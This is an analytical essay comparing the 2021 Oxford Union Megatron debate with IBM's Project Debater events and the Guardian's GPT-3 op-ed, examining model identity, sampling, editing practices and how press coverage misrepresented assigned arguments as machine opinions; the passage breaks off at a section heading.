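# The 2021 Oxford Union Megatron debate compared with earlier staged AI debates and op-eds

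## The Oxford Union event: what the model was, what it was asked and how it was reported

Since 2019 several organisations have publicly presented arguments produced by a machine. In February 2019 IBM's Project Debater software debated Harish Natarajan, a champion debater, in San Francisco, and that November it was used at the Cambridge Union (Fortune, 2019). In September 2020 The Guardian published an op-ed made from text by GPT-3, OpenAI's language model. In December 2021 Alex Connock and Andrew Stephen of Oxford's Saïd Business School presented a language model's speeches for and against the motion that AI will never be ethical at the Oxford Union, a debating society. The Oxford event is the latest and least documented of these, and several outlets got basic facts about it wrong.

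### How a language model writes

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict the next word or word fragment. A person supplies some opening text, the prompt. The model then gives every fragment in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, the software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A short speech takes a few hundred rounds of this. In symbols, the probability of a whole text is

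P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁),

where each factor is the model's estimate for one fragment, given all the fragments before it.

Software that always takes the most likely fragment tends to produce flat, repetitive prose, so most systems sample, which means choosing partly at random while favouring more likely fragments. The documentation of fairseq, a text-generation toolkit from Facebook AI Research, lists three sampling methods. Unconstrained sampling draws from the whole vocabulary, top-k sampling draws only from the k most likely fragments, and top-p sampling draws from the smallest group whose probabilities add up to p.

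Chance can greatly affect what the model writes. Fairseq's *Megatron-11b*, the model that Oxford most likely used, has a perplexity of 10.54 on a standard set of Wikipedia articles, according to its release notes. This means it was on average about as unsure of the next word as someone choosing evenly among ten or eleven words. That uncertainty compounds over a hundred words, so two runs from the same prompt can produce quite different text. Stephen wrote in *We taught an AI system to impersonate Shakespeare and Oscar Wilde* (2022) that the same prompt gives a different answer each time.

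This is also why a model can argue either side of a motion. Its training text includes arguments that machines will never be moral and arguments that they will. If the prompt sets up a speech for the motion, the model is likely to continue with the sort of thing proposers write, and changing "for" to "against" makes opposing arguments likely instead. A model might still lean one way across many prompts, but only repeated, controlled testing could show that.

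A model assigned one side of a debate doesn't always stick to it, though. Once it has generated a sentence that wanders off the point, that sentence becomes part of the text it continues, and the next sentence may wander further. Chat assistants now get additional training to follow instructions, but the release notes for Megatron-11b describe only training on next-word prediction. An instruction to oppose a motion would therefore have influenced it just as any other text in the prompt would.

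### The debate, motion by motion

The event closed the first year of the school's postgraduate Diploma in Artificial Intelligence for Business, which Connock and Stephen direct. Earlier sessions had covered automated stock trading in Singapore and facial recognition in US policing. Professor Michael Smets chaired the students' debate at the Union, and the organisers added a language model to the speakers. The organisers' account first appeared in The Conversation, where academics write for general readers, and spread through reprints such as The Next Web's *We invited an AI to debate its own ethics* (2021). Saïd Business School also published a shorter report.

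The main motion was "This house believes that AI will never be ethical". The speech for it describes AI as "a tool" that people use for good and bad, and recommends "no AI at all" as the only way to avoid an arms race. The organisers then asked for a speech against the motion, which begins "AI will be ethical" and predicts that AI will make "something that is better than the best human beings". The evidence it gives is "I've seen it first hand". The model is a text predictor and has seen nothing first hand, but human speakers use that phrase at that point in a speech, which is enough to explain why the model produced it.

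A second motion was "Leaders without technical expertise are a danger to their organization". The speech in favour advised executives to "be willing to give up some control" and added, "You can outsource your AI work to experts". The speech against warned that a company without a vision of its AI strategy is "not prepared for the next wave of technological disruption". The organisers, Connock and Stephen, saw this as a change of policy, from outsourcing AI work to keeping AI knowledge in-house.

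Both published excerpts seem to fit the opposite side of the motion at least as well as their own. A lack of technical expertise is less dangerous if leaders can simply hire outside experts, and that helps the opposition. But if leaders must work out how AI fits the business or fall behind, their ignorance is more dangerous, which helps the proposers. The full speeches may have gone on to support their assigned sides, but nobody published them.

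The third motion was "Data will become the most fought-over resource of the 21st century". The speech for it argued that providing information, "rather than the ability to provide goods and services", would define the century's economy. The organisers quoted one sentence from the speech against it, which predicted that data about people "will be stored and used in ways that we cannot even imagine", and found this worrying. According to the account The Next Web carried, the model "simply couldn't, or wouldn't" make the case against the motion and undermined its own position.

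The published evidence is one sentence from one output. That is too little to support "couldn't", which is a claim about every speech the model might have produced from that prompt, or "wouldn't", which credits it with a preference. A simpler explanation is that this output drifted from its instruction, as the leadership speeches seem to have done. Silicon UK, a technology trade site, called the counter-argument "nebulous", which seems about right because the sentence is about surveillance and doesn't address whether anyone will fight over data.

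Repeated runs would have gone a long way towards settling the question. If the model opposed the motion in half of its outputs, a single run would have a 50% chance of failing. Twenty failures in twenty runs would be much harder to put down to luck, since even a model that succeeded only 14% of the time would have about a 5% chance of failing every run. A weaker version of the organisers' reading is plausible. News text from the late 2010s probably describes data as a precious resource far more often than as an overrated one, and a model trained on it might well lean that way. But that would be a statistical tendency, and one output is too little to measure it.

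Silicon UK reported that the model contributed written arguments and that someone read them out, but it didn't name the reader. Nothing in the organisers' article suggests that the model answered the students' speeches or took questions. Neither that article nor the school's report gives an audience vote or a winner.

### Which model it was

The organisers' article calls the speaker "the Megatron Transformer" and credits it to a research team at the chip maker Nvidia, building on earlier work by Google. The school's report repeats the credit but gives a fuller name, Megatron 11B. That name suggests the model was not Nvidia's, because Facebook AI Research released Megatron-11b. Fairseq's release log dates the release to April 2020. The model has 11 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

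Nvidia contributed to it indirectly. Its 2019 paper, *Megatron-LM*, describes how to train models too large for one chip, and Facebook followed that approach by splitting each layer of the network across eight processors. Google's earlier contributions were the 2018 model BERT and the transformer design that all these systems share.

The training data make the stronger case. According to the release notes, Facebook trained Megatron-11b on the same text as RoBERTa, an earlier model of its own. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, describe that text as follows:

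- English Wikipedia and a collection of books, 16 gigabytes together
- 63 million English news articles, collected between September 2016 and February 2019, 76 gigabytes
- OpenWebText, a set of web pages, 38 gigabytes
- Stories, a story-like selection of web text, 31 gigabytes

The organisers listed the whole of English Wikipedia, 63 million English news articles from 2016–19 and 38 gigabytes of "Reddit discourse". The 63 million and 38 gigabyte figures both appear in the RoBERTa description. The organisers also listed "a huge number of creative commons sources", which matches nothing in that description. Somebody may have misread "CC", which in such dataset names stands for Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

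The other models with Megatron in their names fit less well. Nvidia's own language models used a different news collection, RealNews. Nvidia's *Megatron LM 345M*, which the company offered for download, is also far too small to be labelled 11B. The largest model, Megatron-Turing NLG 530B, which Nvidia and Microsoft announced in October 2021, was trained on a much broader mix of text. According to *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022), most of its datasets came from the Pile, a public collection of text for training language models, and two recent snapshots of Common Crawl made up nearly 29% of the training mix. The sizes and dates of the larger models below come from Thompson (2021), whose website tracks language models and their training data.

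| Model | Released by | Parameters | Training text | Fit with the Oxford accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | Nvidia, August 2019 | 8.3 billion | Wikipedia, RealNews, OpenWebText, CC-Stories (174 GB) | Company fits; size and news collection don't |
| Megatron LM 345M | Nvidia | 345 million | The same four sources | Company fits; size and news collection don't |
| Megatron-11b | Facebook AI Research, April 2020 | 11 billion | RoBERTa's data (about 160 GB) | Name, size and data figures fit; company doesn't |
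| Megatron-Turing NLG | Nvidia and Microsoft, October 2021 | 530 billion | Parts of the Pile, Common Crawl, RealNews, CC-Stories | Company fits in part; size and data don't |

So the Oxford model was very probably Facebook's Megatron-11b, but this is inferred from the name and figures in the organisers' description, because they never published a link, a version number or a log. The name and figures may also share a source. Thompson's page gives the name Megatron-11B, the 63 million articles and the 38 gigabytes together, and its line about Nvidia and Google is close to the organisers' wording. If the organisers took their description from that page, or from something like it, the name and figures count as one piece of evidence.

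On the same page, Thompson told readers they could try Megatron-11B on a website called InferKit. This would have been convenient for a business course, because the published code needs eight processors to run the model. But Thompson has revised the page since 2021, no published account connects the organisers with InferKit, and it is not known how they accessed the model.

Two phrases in the organisers' description are misleading, whichever model it was. The 38 gigabytes they described as Reddit discourse are the text of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Liu and colleagues explain that OpenWebText kept a page if its link got at least three upvotes, as a way of finding pages that people thought worth reading. The model learned from those pages, not from the discussions on Reddit. The organisers joked that the Reddit material "must be a pretty depressing read", and the headline of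 Dawson (2021), *An AI trained on Reddit has warned researchers*, makes the same mistake.

The other phrase is "supervised learning tools". In supervised learning, people label each example with the right answer, such as marking a review as positive or a scan as healthy. Language models of this kind learn by predicting the next word in unlabelled text. The text itself supplies the answer, so this is usually called self-supervised learning. The difference matters in a debate about ethics because readers who took "supervised" literally could think somebody had taught the model correct answers about right and wrong, but its training involved no such step.

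### What changed between the published versions

The most widely repeated line is "We are not smart enough to make AI ethical". The organisers' article inserts "the AIs" in square brackets after "We", so that the machines seem to be admitting their own limits. The Independent's reprint, Connock and Stephen's *We got an AI to debate itself, so what did it say?*, has the same insertion. Saïd Business School's text has only "We". Silicon UK included the gloss in its reporter's own sentence, writing that AIs themselves were "not smart enough".

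The insertion is probably wrong. The sentence before it ends with "only good and bad humans", and the people who might make AI ethical are its human developers. Another passage that the organisers quoted speaks of AI "embedded into our brains", where "our" can only mean human. The model also learned from text that people wrote, in which "we" ordinarily means people. Without the brackets, the line is a common remark in human commentary on technology, and it became startling when an editor attributed it to the machines.

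Sources also disagree about which speech the brain passage belongs to, and only the full output could settle the question. In the organisers' article it follows the speech for the motion, before the heading "Switching sides", and Silicon UK treats it as part of that speech. The school prints it after both speeches and attaches it to neither. Felton (2021), in *An Advanced AI Gave An Unsettling Answer During A Debate With Humans*, places it on the side against the motion, as the start of "a more hopeful tone". If it belongs to the speech in favour, that speech contained both a recommendation to have no AI and a hopeful vision of conscious AI inside human heads, which would be another case of drift.

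Published versions also contain smaller changes. The organisers' version of the speech in favour has an ellipsis before "In the end" to mark a cut. The school's version omits the ellipsis, so its readers couldn't tell that anything was missing. Silicon UK dropped the word "only" from the line about humans and printed that there is no such thing as "'good' AI and 'bad' humans", which reverses the original meaning.

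Some outlets also changed details of the model. Felton named its training set as "the pile", while still quoting the 63 million articles and the 38 gigabytes. The Lifeboat Foundation, a futurist group, ran an unsigned item on its site, *Reddit-trained artificial intelligence warns researchers about… itself*, which attributed the speech to Megatron-Turing, a 530-billion-parameter model nearly fifty times the size of the one probably used. Nvidia and Microsoft had announced Megatron-Turing only two months earlier, so the confusion is understandable.

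The most common distortion was to present the side the model had been assigned as its own opinion. The World Economic Forum reprinted Connock and Stephen's *Will AI ever be ethical?* with the answer "Not according to itself" in the headline and a summary that described researchers as simply asking an AI the question. The games site 80 Level's *NVIDIA's AI Confessed That It Will Never Be Ethical* presented the speech as a confession. Dawson wrote that "it appeared the Megatron agreed" with the motion. Felton did report the speech against the motion, but said it conflicted with what the model had produced when "allowed to speak without this instruction", which implied that the speech in favour was spontaneous. The model argued for the motion because the organisers had put it among the proposers, and it argued against the motion when they asked it to.

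The organisers didn't publish the prompts, the sampling settings, the number of outputs for each speech or the complete texts, so readers can't check any of this. They also didn't describe how they chose the passages or what they cut, though the ellipses show that they cut something. A speech is much more impressive if it was the first output than if it was the best of thirty, and the published accounts are consistent with either.

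### From "its own views" to "statistically exploring"

Connock and Stephen encouraged readers to treat the speeches as the model's opinions. Their article says that after such extensive research the model "forms its own views", and the school's report went further, describing it as "programmed to form its own views". Predicting the next word is a different task from forming views, and the speeches on both sides of each motion give no sign of a settled view. The article's closing description of AI as a "morally agnostic" debater fits the evidence better, as does Connock's remark in the school's report that inviting the model was "a fascinating but completely relevant gimmick".

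The organisers' language had changed by June 2022, when they held a second Union debate, on whether AI would soon create most of the world's content. The speeches were in the style of Shakespeare, Oscar Wilde, Winston Churchill and Jane Austen's Mrs Bennet. A New York agency, Intentful, had trained the system on about 100,000 words for each voice. This time Stephen disclosed at least one instruction, a request for a play about the motion in Wilde's style. The system also seems to have been run several times. His article includes two different Shakespearean poems against the motion, and he mentioned that "Shakespeare" had at one point started producing sonnets.

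Saïd Business School's report of this second debate quotes Connock as denying that AI is "being creative" and describing it as "merely statistically exploring training datasets". Google had just suspended an engineer who claimed that its LaMDA model was sentient, which probably influenced his remarks, and both organisers were keen to distance their event from that claim. His description applies equally to the speeches of December 2021, which came out of the same kind of process, but the school didn't apply it to them. Its report ends by recalling the earlier debate and describes the model used there as "concluding" that nothing short of "no AI at all" would keep the technology from growing too powerful.

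## Project Debater against Harish Natarajan: how the system argued and how it was scored

IBM documented its debate far more fully than the Oxford organisers documented theirs. Two years after the event, *An autonomous debating system* (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021) described each part of Project Debater, included a transcript of its debate with Harish Natarajan and reported tests on dozens of other motions. The paper is the developers' own account, since Noam Slonim led the project at IBM, but it is detailed enough to show where the system's words came from.

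### The debate in San Francisco

The debate took place on 11 February 2019, on the eve of IBM's Think conference, in front of several hundred people. Project Debater argued that governments should subsidise preschool. Natarajan, a grand finalist at the 2016 World Universities Debating Championships, argued against. IBM ran the event with Intelligence Squared US, an organisation that stages public debates. Both sides learned the motion 15 minutes beforehand. They took turns giving a four-minute opening speech, a four-minute second speech and a two-minute summary.

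On stage, the system appeared as a tall black screen and spoke in a female voice. It told Natarajan, "I suspect you've never debated a machine. Welcome to the future," according to a Mercury News report carried by Government Technology. IBM's team had scripted the greeting for live events and, as Slonim and colleagues note, presented it to the audience as scripted.

IBM also chose the topic, so it could pick one that newspapers had covered well, although the system hadn't trained on this motion and had no internet connection. IBM's later tests showed that such coverage matters a great deal.

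Project Debater cited studies linking preschool to better health, higher income and less crime. Natarajan replied that subsidies were a giveaway to middle-class parents, many of whom already paid for preschool, and that a government with a limited budget could help poor families more in other ways. He came back to the budget several times, and according to TechTarget's *IBM's Project Debater loses debate but shows off AI prowess* (2019), the system largely failed to answer him. iTnews' *IBM's Project Debater loses live debate to human champion* (2019) pointed out that the system also dated a quotation from former Australian prime minister Gough Whitlam to 1973, though it came from a 1972 speech.

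### How the system built a speech

Project Debater was a pipeline of separate programs, some of them neural networks, rather than one language model continuing a prompt. The programs found existing sentences, judged which side each one supported and arranged them into speeches.

The largest share of the material came from argument mining. Long before the debate, the software had split about 400 million newspaper articles from 2011–2018 into sentences and indexed them by their words, the names they mentioned and the Wikipedia topics they touched on. Given a motion, the software searched this index for claims (short statements that take a side) and evidence (sentences that give some reason to think a claim true or false). Neural networks ranked the results by how likely each was to be a relevant argument, and other components then classified each one as supporting or opposing the motion. The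 system could also search related topics. For a motion about America's two-party system, for example, it might look for arguments about multi-party systems and determine which side they supported.

The system also drew on a store of general arguments that people had written, or had extracted automatically and then edited. If the motion proposed banning something, for instance, the store could supply the argument that bans create black markets. It also held quotations, analogies and framing passages. During the debate, Project Debater asked whether its opponents would "prefer poor people on their doorsteps, begging for money". That line would suit almost any debate about welfare, so it may well have come from the store.

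To rebut Natarajan, the system first listed claims he might make. It took these from its own search for opposing arguments, from the store and, if the site covered the topic, from iDebate, a website of debating arguments. IBM's Watson software transcribed his speech, and other components checked which predicted claims he had made. The system then chose a response, either a counter-argument that the store paired with the claim or a mined sentence on the same subject that seemed to oppose it. Certain words, such as "harmful", could also trigger a prepared reply. The system would not directly answer an objection that was missing from the list or that the matching step failed to recognise, which could be what happened with his point about the limited budget.

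Finally, a rule-based program removed near-duplicates, grouped the remaining arguments by theme, picked the strongest groups, smoothed the wording and fitted the paragraphs into a template. Slonim and colleagues measured what the finished speeches contained, averaged over 78 test motions:

| Content | Share of words | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Mined arguments | 41.8% | Newspaper articles |
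| General arguments | 27.0% | The hand-written or hand-edited store |
| Canned text | 17.6% | Stock phrases |
| Rebuttal | 11.3% | Mined sentences and prepared responses |
| Rebuttal leads | 2.4% | Predicted claims of the opponent |

"An autonomous debating system" emphasises that less than 18% of Project Debater's words were canned. But people had also written or edited the general arguments, so about 45% of the words were prepared for the system, not counting any prepared rebuttals. Most of the rest came from journalism.

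This makes one of IBM's descriptions misleading. IBM Research's *AI learns the art of debate*, which announced two earlier debates in 2018, credited the system with "its own, unscripted reasoning". Felix's *‘Should we subsidise pre-schools?’* (2019), from a student newspaper, repeated the phrase in describing the Natarajan debate. Nobody had written a speech about preschool in advance, so "unscripted" is a fair description of how the system selected and ordered its sentences, but much less so of the sentences themselves, nearly all of which people had written before the debate.

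### What the vote measured

Intelligence Squared used a before-and-after vote. Felix gives the fullest figures, from which the last undecided share follows by subtraction:

| Position on subsidising preschool | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| For (Project Debater) | 79% | 62% | −17 points |
| Against (Natarajan) | 13% | 30% | +17 points |
| Undecided | 8% | 8% | 0 |

The audience voted on preschool subsidies, not on who had debated better. Natarajan won because his side gained more support during the debate, although twice as many people still disagreed with him as agreed.

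Project Debater lost the same 17 points that Natarajan gained. VentureBeat (2019) mistakenly treated this as 17% changing their minds on each side and reported that the two "appeared to fight to a draw."

The starting positions were very uneven, as Slonim and colleagues point out. Project Debater could win over at most the 21% of the audience who didn't already agree with it, while Natarajan could win over 87%. This ruled out a large gain for Project Debater, but it doesn't by itself explain why the system's support fell from 79% to 62%.

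The imbalance could still have contributed to that loss, because a side with more supporters has more of them to lose. Suppose that the same fraction s of each side's supporters crossed over and the undecided stayed put. The share in favour would then be

79 − 79s + 13s = 79 − 66s,

which equals 62 when s is about 0.26. About 20% of the audience would have left Project Debater's side and about 3% would have joined it. So the published result is consistent with two speakers who were equally good at converting each other's supporters. It is also consistent with Natarajan converting 17% of the audience and the machine converting nobody. Telling these apart would take each person's pair of votes, which *Winning a Debate*, an analysis of the organiser's data, says Intelligence Squared has recorded since 2012.

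The swing was larger than the average in earlier debates. Drutman (2016), in *How to Win at Intelligence Squared US*, analysed 119 of them and found that the winning side gained 10.3 points on average, counting only people who had taken a side. On that measure, support for preschool subsidies fell 18.5 points, from about 86% to 67%. Popular positions tended to lose support in these debates, but Drutman found much less of this pattern on economic and political topics, which seem to include preschool subsidies. Carville and Kahn (2019), in *IBM’s AI ‘Miss Debater’ Was Strong on Facts, Short on Emotion*, wrote that IBM "came close" to winning, but it did not come close by the organiser's own measure.

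It is harder to say why Natarajan won. He may have been the better debater or had the better arguments, since a budget objection could be new to people who had only thought of preschool as a good thing. Project Debater's voice may have mattered too. TechTarget described it as monotone and irregular, and attributed the result to clunky transitions and the unanswered point about budgets. A human defending the same motion before a similar audience might also have lost ground, and without that comparison we can't tell from a single vote how much of the result was due to the speaker and how much to the side.

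The voters weren't a cross-section of the public either. The event was attached to an IBM conference. One attendee TechTarget interviewed was an IBM customer, and another did design work for IBM products. Government Technology put the crowd at about 700, of whom 416 voted both times.

The votes at the two debates in June 2018 are even weaker evidence. Project Debater argued for subsidising space exploration against Noa Ovadia, a former Israeli champion, and for more telemedicine against Dan Zafrir. The Irish Times scored the evening "man 1, machine 1". Cutter gave the first debate to Ovadia and the second to the machine, but noted that the audience included many IBM researchers who were rooting for it. IBM had picked both motions from a curated list, and VentureBeat reported that the human debaters had practised with the system beforehand.

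### Who taught the audience more

The San Francisco audience also said which side had better enriched their knowledge. Project Debater won by 58% to 20% according to Felix, almost 60% to 20% according to Synced (2019), and more than 50% to about 20% according to VentureBeat.

Government Technology reported that Natarajan was better at enriching the audience's knowledge "as it argued that preschool should be subsidized", but this is probably an editing error, with Natarajan's name in place of Project Debater's. Natarajan argued against the subsidies, and a reporter would be unlikely to call him "it".

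This question suited IBM's stated purpose better than the vote did. iTnews reported that Ranit Aharonov, the project's manager, said at the event that out-debating humans was "not really an interesting goal" and that the system would succeed if people saw how it could improve their decisions. Slonim later said in Scientific American's *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too* that the system had scored significantly higher than its opponents on this question in almost all its debates.

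The answers measure how much people felt they had learned. Nobody tested what they remembered or whether it was true. A speech full of studies and statistics will probably feel informative even when some details are wrong, as the date of the Whitlam quotation was. The result does show that people can feel informed by a speaker without moving towards that speaker's position, since this audience credited Project Debater with teaching it more but shifted 17 points towards Natarajan's side.

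### Blind tests on 78 motions

Slonim and colleagues considered audience votes a poor measure of their system, partly because personal opinions affect votes and live debates are hard to repeat. So they ran two tests in which crowd workers rated speeches without knowing their source.

The first evaluation covered opening speeches on 78 motions. Fifteen people rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening speech for the motion. Project Debater's competitors included a system that summarises documents, an argument search engine and GPT-2, OpenAI's predecessor to GPT-3. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, or trained it further for this task, and had it write whole speeches. They also had GPT-2 produce separate arguments, which they strung together. Two more baselines strung together arguments that people had written or checked by hand. Nearly every motion also had two speeches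 by expert human debaters.

Project Debater scored significantly higher than all the baselines and significantly lower than the experts, though the authors describe it as "rather close" to them. Strikingly, it beat the collections of human-written and human-checked arguments. Some of that advantage probably came from structure, since a list of good arguments has no introduction and nothing connecting its points. We can infer little about the Oxford event from the win over GPT-2, because even the largest GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and the Oxford model probably had 11 billion.

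In the second test, which was closer to a debate, twenty people read an opening speech by Project Debater, an opposing speech by a human expert and a second speech by Project Debater that was supposed to include a rebuttal. They rated whether the first speaker was giving "a decent performance". The average rating was 4 or more on 50 of the 78 motions (64%) and above the neutral score of 3 on 75 of them.

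This is good evidence that the system worked on many subjects besides preschool. But "decent" is a low standard, and the human speech in the middle was originally a reply to someone else's opening, so nobody in this test attacked Project Debater's own arguments. The paper lists other limits. The raters judged only the machine's side and read text instead of watching a live debate, and the system was compared with simple controls, such as a second speech taken from a different motion. No experienced human went through the same test.

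A closer analysis of 36 further motions showed the system's typical errors. It put arguments on the wrong side, included off-topic sentences and quoted others that made no sense out of context. Sometimes one mistake affected a whole debate. On a motion to increase the use of artificial insemination, it used arguments about livestock. On a motion to stop subsidising athletes, it talked at length about sports injuries and only partly addressed the subsidies.

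The system's scores depended heavily on how much material it had. On the motions where raters scored it highest, it produced an average of 1,496 words across its three speeches, compared with 793 on those where they scored it lowest. It discarded any sentence with a low confidence score, so it had little left to use when newspapers had written little on a topic. IBM's control over the topic matters because a motion absent from the training data can still be easy for the system if the press has argued about it for years.

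Slonim and colleagues concluded that debate lay outside AI's "comfort zone", where "humans still prevail". They argued that, unlike in chess or Go, there is often no clear winner in a debate, the moves are hard to list or value, the audience has to be able to follow the winning strategy, and structured records are too scarce to train on. They also thought it implausible that a single neural model could do the whole job. These judgements were reasonable in 2021. Scientific American's *An IBM AI Debates Humans* quotes an outside expert who watched the 2019 debate, Chris Reed of the University of Dundee, calling the system both "far from perfect" and a "tour de force". But the prediction about single models now looks wrong, because one language model can write a case and answer an opponent.

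### Both sides at the Cambridge Union

IBM used a different format at the Cambridge Union on 21 November 2019. Project Debater opened for both sides of the motion that AI will bring more harm than good, and then two people on each side continued the debate. Natarajan took part again, this time with one of the machine's speeches supporting his side.

The system also worked from different material, more than 1,100 short arguments that people had submitted through a website at IBM's invitation. Kahn (2019), in *IBM Showcases A.I. That Can Parse Arguments In Cambridge Union Debate*, reported that it classed 570 as supporting the motion and 511 as opposing it, and discarded others as irrelevant. It then reduced each set to five themes, with a few sentences of support for each. The system filtered out obscenities and racist remarks, which some people had submitted, apparently hoping to hear them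 read out. It made at least one plain mistake, using an argument about bias as a point in AI's favour.

Mitchell (2020), in *Debating with Robots*, describes the change as a shift in IBM's aim, from testing whether a machine could hold its own against a person to presenting it, at Cambridge, as an aid to human thinking. His analysis of the transcript gives this some support. The human speakers mentioned Project Debater 17 times, and six of those mentions addressed a specific argument it had made. That isn't many over four speeches, and some were probably made out of courtesy.

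The machine's jokes got more attention. In one speech it said that its job at IBM was secure, "at least I hope so". When an audience member asked how it made jokes, Slonim explained that it had a bank of prepared humorous comments and tried to choose the right moment for one. Someone then objected that a machine joking about being a machine would make people think it was conscious, and Slonim replied that it wasn't. People at IBM had put these first-person lines into the system to make it more engaging, whereas the Oxford model produced "I've seen it first hand" through next-word prediction.

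At the end, the audience narrowly rejected the motion. Kahn gives the vote against as 52.1%, while KVIA's *IBM computer struggles in Cambridge debate on the dangers of AI*, a reprinted CNN report, gives 51%. The two accounts also differ on whether the audience numbered 300 or about 500. If 300 people voted and Kahn's percentage is right, the margin was about a dozen votes.

The vote can't measure how persuasive Project Debater was, because the system opened for both sides and people made the rest of the case. Neither report mentions an earlier vote, so there is no way to tell whether anyone changed their mind. The submissions had leaned slightly towards the motion, but they can't replace a first vote, because the people who sent them weren't necessarily in the room. The result is also hard to interpret as a poll on AI. Gates Cambridge's *Humans and robot to debate the future of AI* (2019)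 had announced the motion with the words "in the next decade", which the version debated left out, and someone could easily expect AI to do harm over ten years and good over fifty. Global News' *IBM’s computer debater faces off against itself, comes out a winner* (2019) treated the evening as a victory for the machine, although it had also opened for the losing side.

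## The Guardian's GPT-3 op-ed: prompts, eight outputs and human editing

Project Debater needed a team of specialists and an index of 400 million articles. By the end of 2019, one journalist could get passable prose on almost any subject from a general language model. Tom Standage of The Economist used GPT-2 for an interview, and the Guardian's op-ed followed nine months later. Both publications chose what to print from several outputs and explained how only below the article.

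### The Economist's interview with GPT-2

The interview appeared in The World in 2020, the magazine's annual look ahead. Standage asked GPT-2 about the coming year and introduced its replies as "(unedited) answers to our questions". A link at the bottom led to a Medium post, dated 9 December 2019, in which he explained that he had generated five responses to each question and printed whichever was the most coherent, interesting or amusing. He also wrote that GPT-2 doesn't understand anything and predicts the future no better than a Magic 8-Ball, a fortune-telling toy.

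"Unedited" was true of the wording, because Standage didn't alter the answers he picked. Brendan Dixon, a software architect, objected in Mind Matters' *Did the Economist Really "Interview" an AI?* that people don't normally take the word to allow cherry-picking. He has a point, since a reader of an interview assumes that the printed answer was the only one.

The scientist Gary Marcus went further in The Gradient's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, arguing that the coherence came from the reporter and not from the system, which overstates the case. Standage could only pick a coherent answer if GPT-2 had produced one, so each printed reply shows that the model could do so within five attempts, though the interview doesn't show how often it did.

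### From prompt to published article

Amana Fontanella-Khan, the opinion editor of Guardian US, had the idea for the op-ed after reading a bedtime story written by AI. According to *Guardian opinion editor was ‘blown away’ by AI-written comment piece* (Tobitt, 2020), she worked with Liam Porr, a computer science student at Berkeley. Porr had already got a fake GPT-3 blog post to the top of Hacker News, a technology forum, to show that the model could fool people. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2 and about sixteen times as many as the model Oxford probably used.

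The editors supplied an opening paragraph whose narrator says it is an artificial intelligence, mentions Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end the human race, and promises to convince readers not to worry. The paragraph ends, "Artificial Intelligence will not destroy humans. Believe me." They also instructed GPT-3 to write a short op-ed of around 500 words, in simple and concise language, on "why humans have nothing to fear from AI".

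Porr fed both to GPT-3 and generated eight essays. Fontanella-Khan combined the parts she found most thought-provoking, and the editors cut lines and paragraphs and moved some of the rest. The Guardian published the result on 8 September 2020 under the headline "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" The headline was wrong even apart from the editing, because people wrote the first paragraph.

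The prompts also gave GPT-3 a thesis, a famous opponent to answer and a narrator who spoke as a machine. GPT-3 filled in the rest, sometimes colourfully, as when the narrator announces, "My brain is boiling with ideas!" Bailey's *A Robot Didn’t Write This Article* describes other passages in which the narrator offers to sacrifice itself for humankind, denies wanting to be all-powerful and calls people violent and misguided.

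Nobody published an essay arguing the other side. The Oxford organisers at least asked for speeches for and against each motion, so an attentive reader could see that the model had no fixed position. Guardian readers saw only reassurance from a first-person narrator that the editors had created.

Porr was clear about this, telling Tobitt that "rather than having its own opinion", the model takes a prompt and finds the strings of words that most often go with it on the internet. A prompt about liberal politics, for example, would probably lead to something about high taxes. This is a simplification, because GPT-3 doesn't look anything up and can produce new sentences, but it's right about where the op-ed's position came from. Fontanella-Khan was less consistent. She said the essays varied in tone because people's writing online does, but she also said that GPT-3 had "an interesting perspective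 on things" and was "very aware of human discourses". Her example was an output whose narrator remarked that it wasn't used to being read outside its bubble. She found this perceptive, but people had been writing about online bubbles for years, and GPT-3 had learned from a lot of that writing.

### What the Guardian disclosed

In a note under the article, the editors printed the instruction and the opening paragraph and explained that they had combined parts of eight essays. The Oxford organisers disclosed much less and published no prompts. The Guardian's editors also wrote that each essay was "unique, interesting, and advanced a different argument", that they could have run any one of them whole, and that the piece took less time to edit than many human op-eds, but readers had no way to check these claims.

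The same day, The Next Web's *The Guardian’s GPT-3-generated article is everything wrong with AI media hype* (2020) pointed out that the newspaper hadn't published the original outputs in full or shown its edits, which made it hard to tell whether the model or the editors deserved most of the credit. The editors later published a guide that partly addressed this. They included one complete, unedited output and admitted that good passages had alternated with gibberish.

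That admission is hard to reconcile with the claim that any of the eight could have run whole. The reasons given for generating eight essays also differ. In the note, the editors said they combined the essays to capture GPT-3's different styles and registers, while Tobitt reports that Porr made eight to allow for the model's varying quality. Both could be true, but only the second suggests that a single attempt might have been disappointing. Readers can't tell from one raw output out of eight how large that risk was or how many sentences in the article came from each essay.

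### Why the best of eight looks so good

Suppose that one output in five is good enough to publish. Each attempt then fails 80% of the time, and if the attempts are independent, all eight fail with probability 0.8⁸, or about 17%. The chance of getting at least one publishable essay is therefore

1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.83.

If a model fails four times out of five, an editor with eight outputs still has an 83% chance of finding at least one good one.

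This is also why readers can't infer the model's typical quality from the published result. If half of all outputs were publishable, at least one of the eight would be publishable 99.6% of the time, and if only one in ten were, the figure would still be 57%. A good article is more likely than not in both cases, so it is weak evidence that the model usually writes well.

Splicing has a much bigger effect, because the good passages can come from different essays. In a simple example, every essay has five paragraphs, and each paragraph independently has a one-in-five chance of being good.

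| Method | Chance of five good paragraphs |
|---|---|
| Print the first essay | 0.03% |
| Print the best of eight essays | 0.26% |
| Take the best paragraphs from all eight | 92% |

The last figure, 92%, is so high because eight essays contain 40 paragraphs, of which eight will be good on average, and the editor needs only five. These numbers are invented for illustration. The figure would be lower in practice because real paragraphs aren't independent, and the editor needs five that fit together without repeating each other. But the Guardian's eight essays all continued the same opening and argued for the same thesis, so their paragraphs were probably easier to combine than most.

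Marcus noted that GPT-2 was fairly good at sticking to a topic but started to wander over long passages. If GPT-3 had the same tendency, splicing short extracts together would also hide it, because the editors decided what came next.

### Was this ordinary editing?

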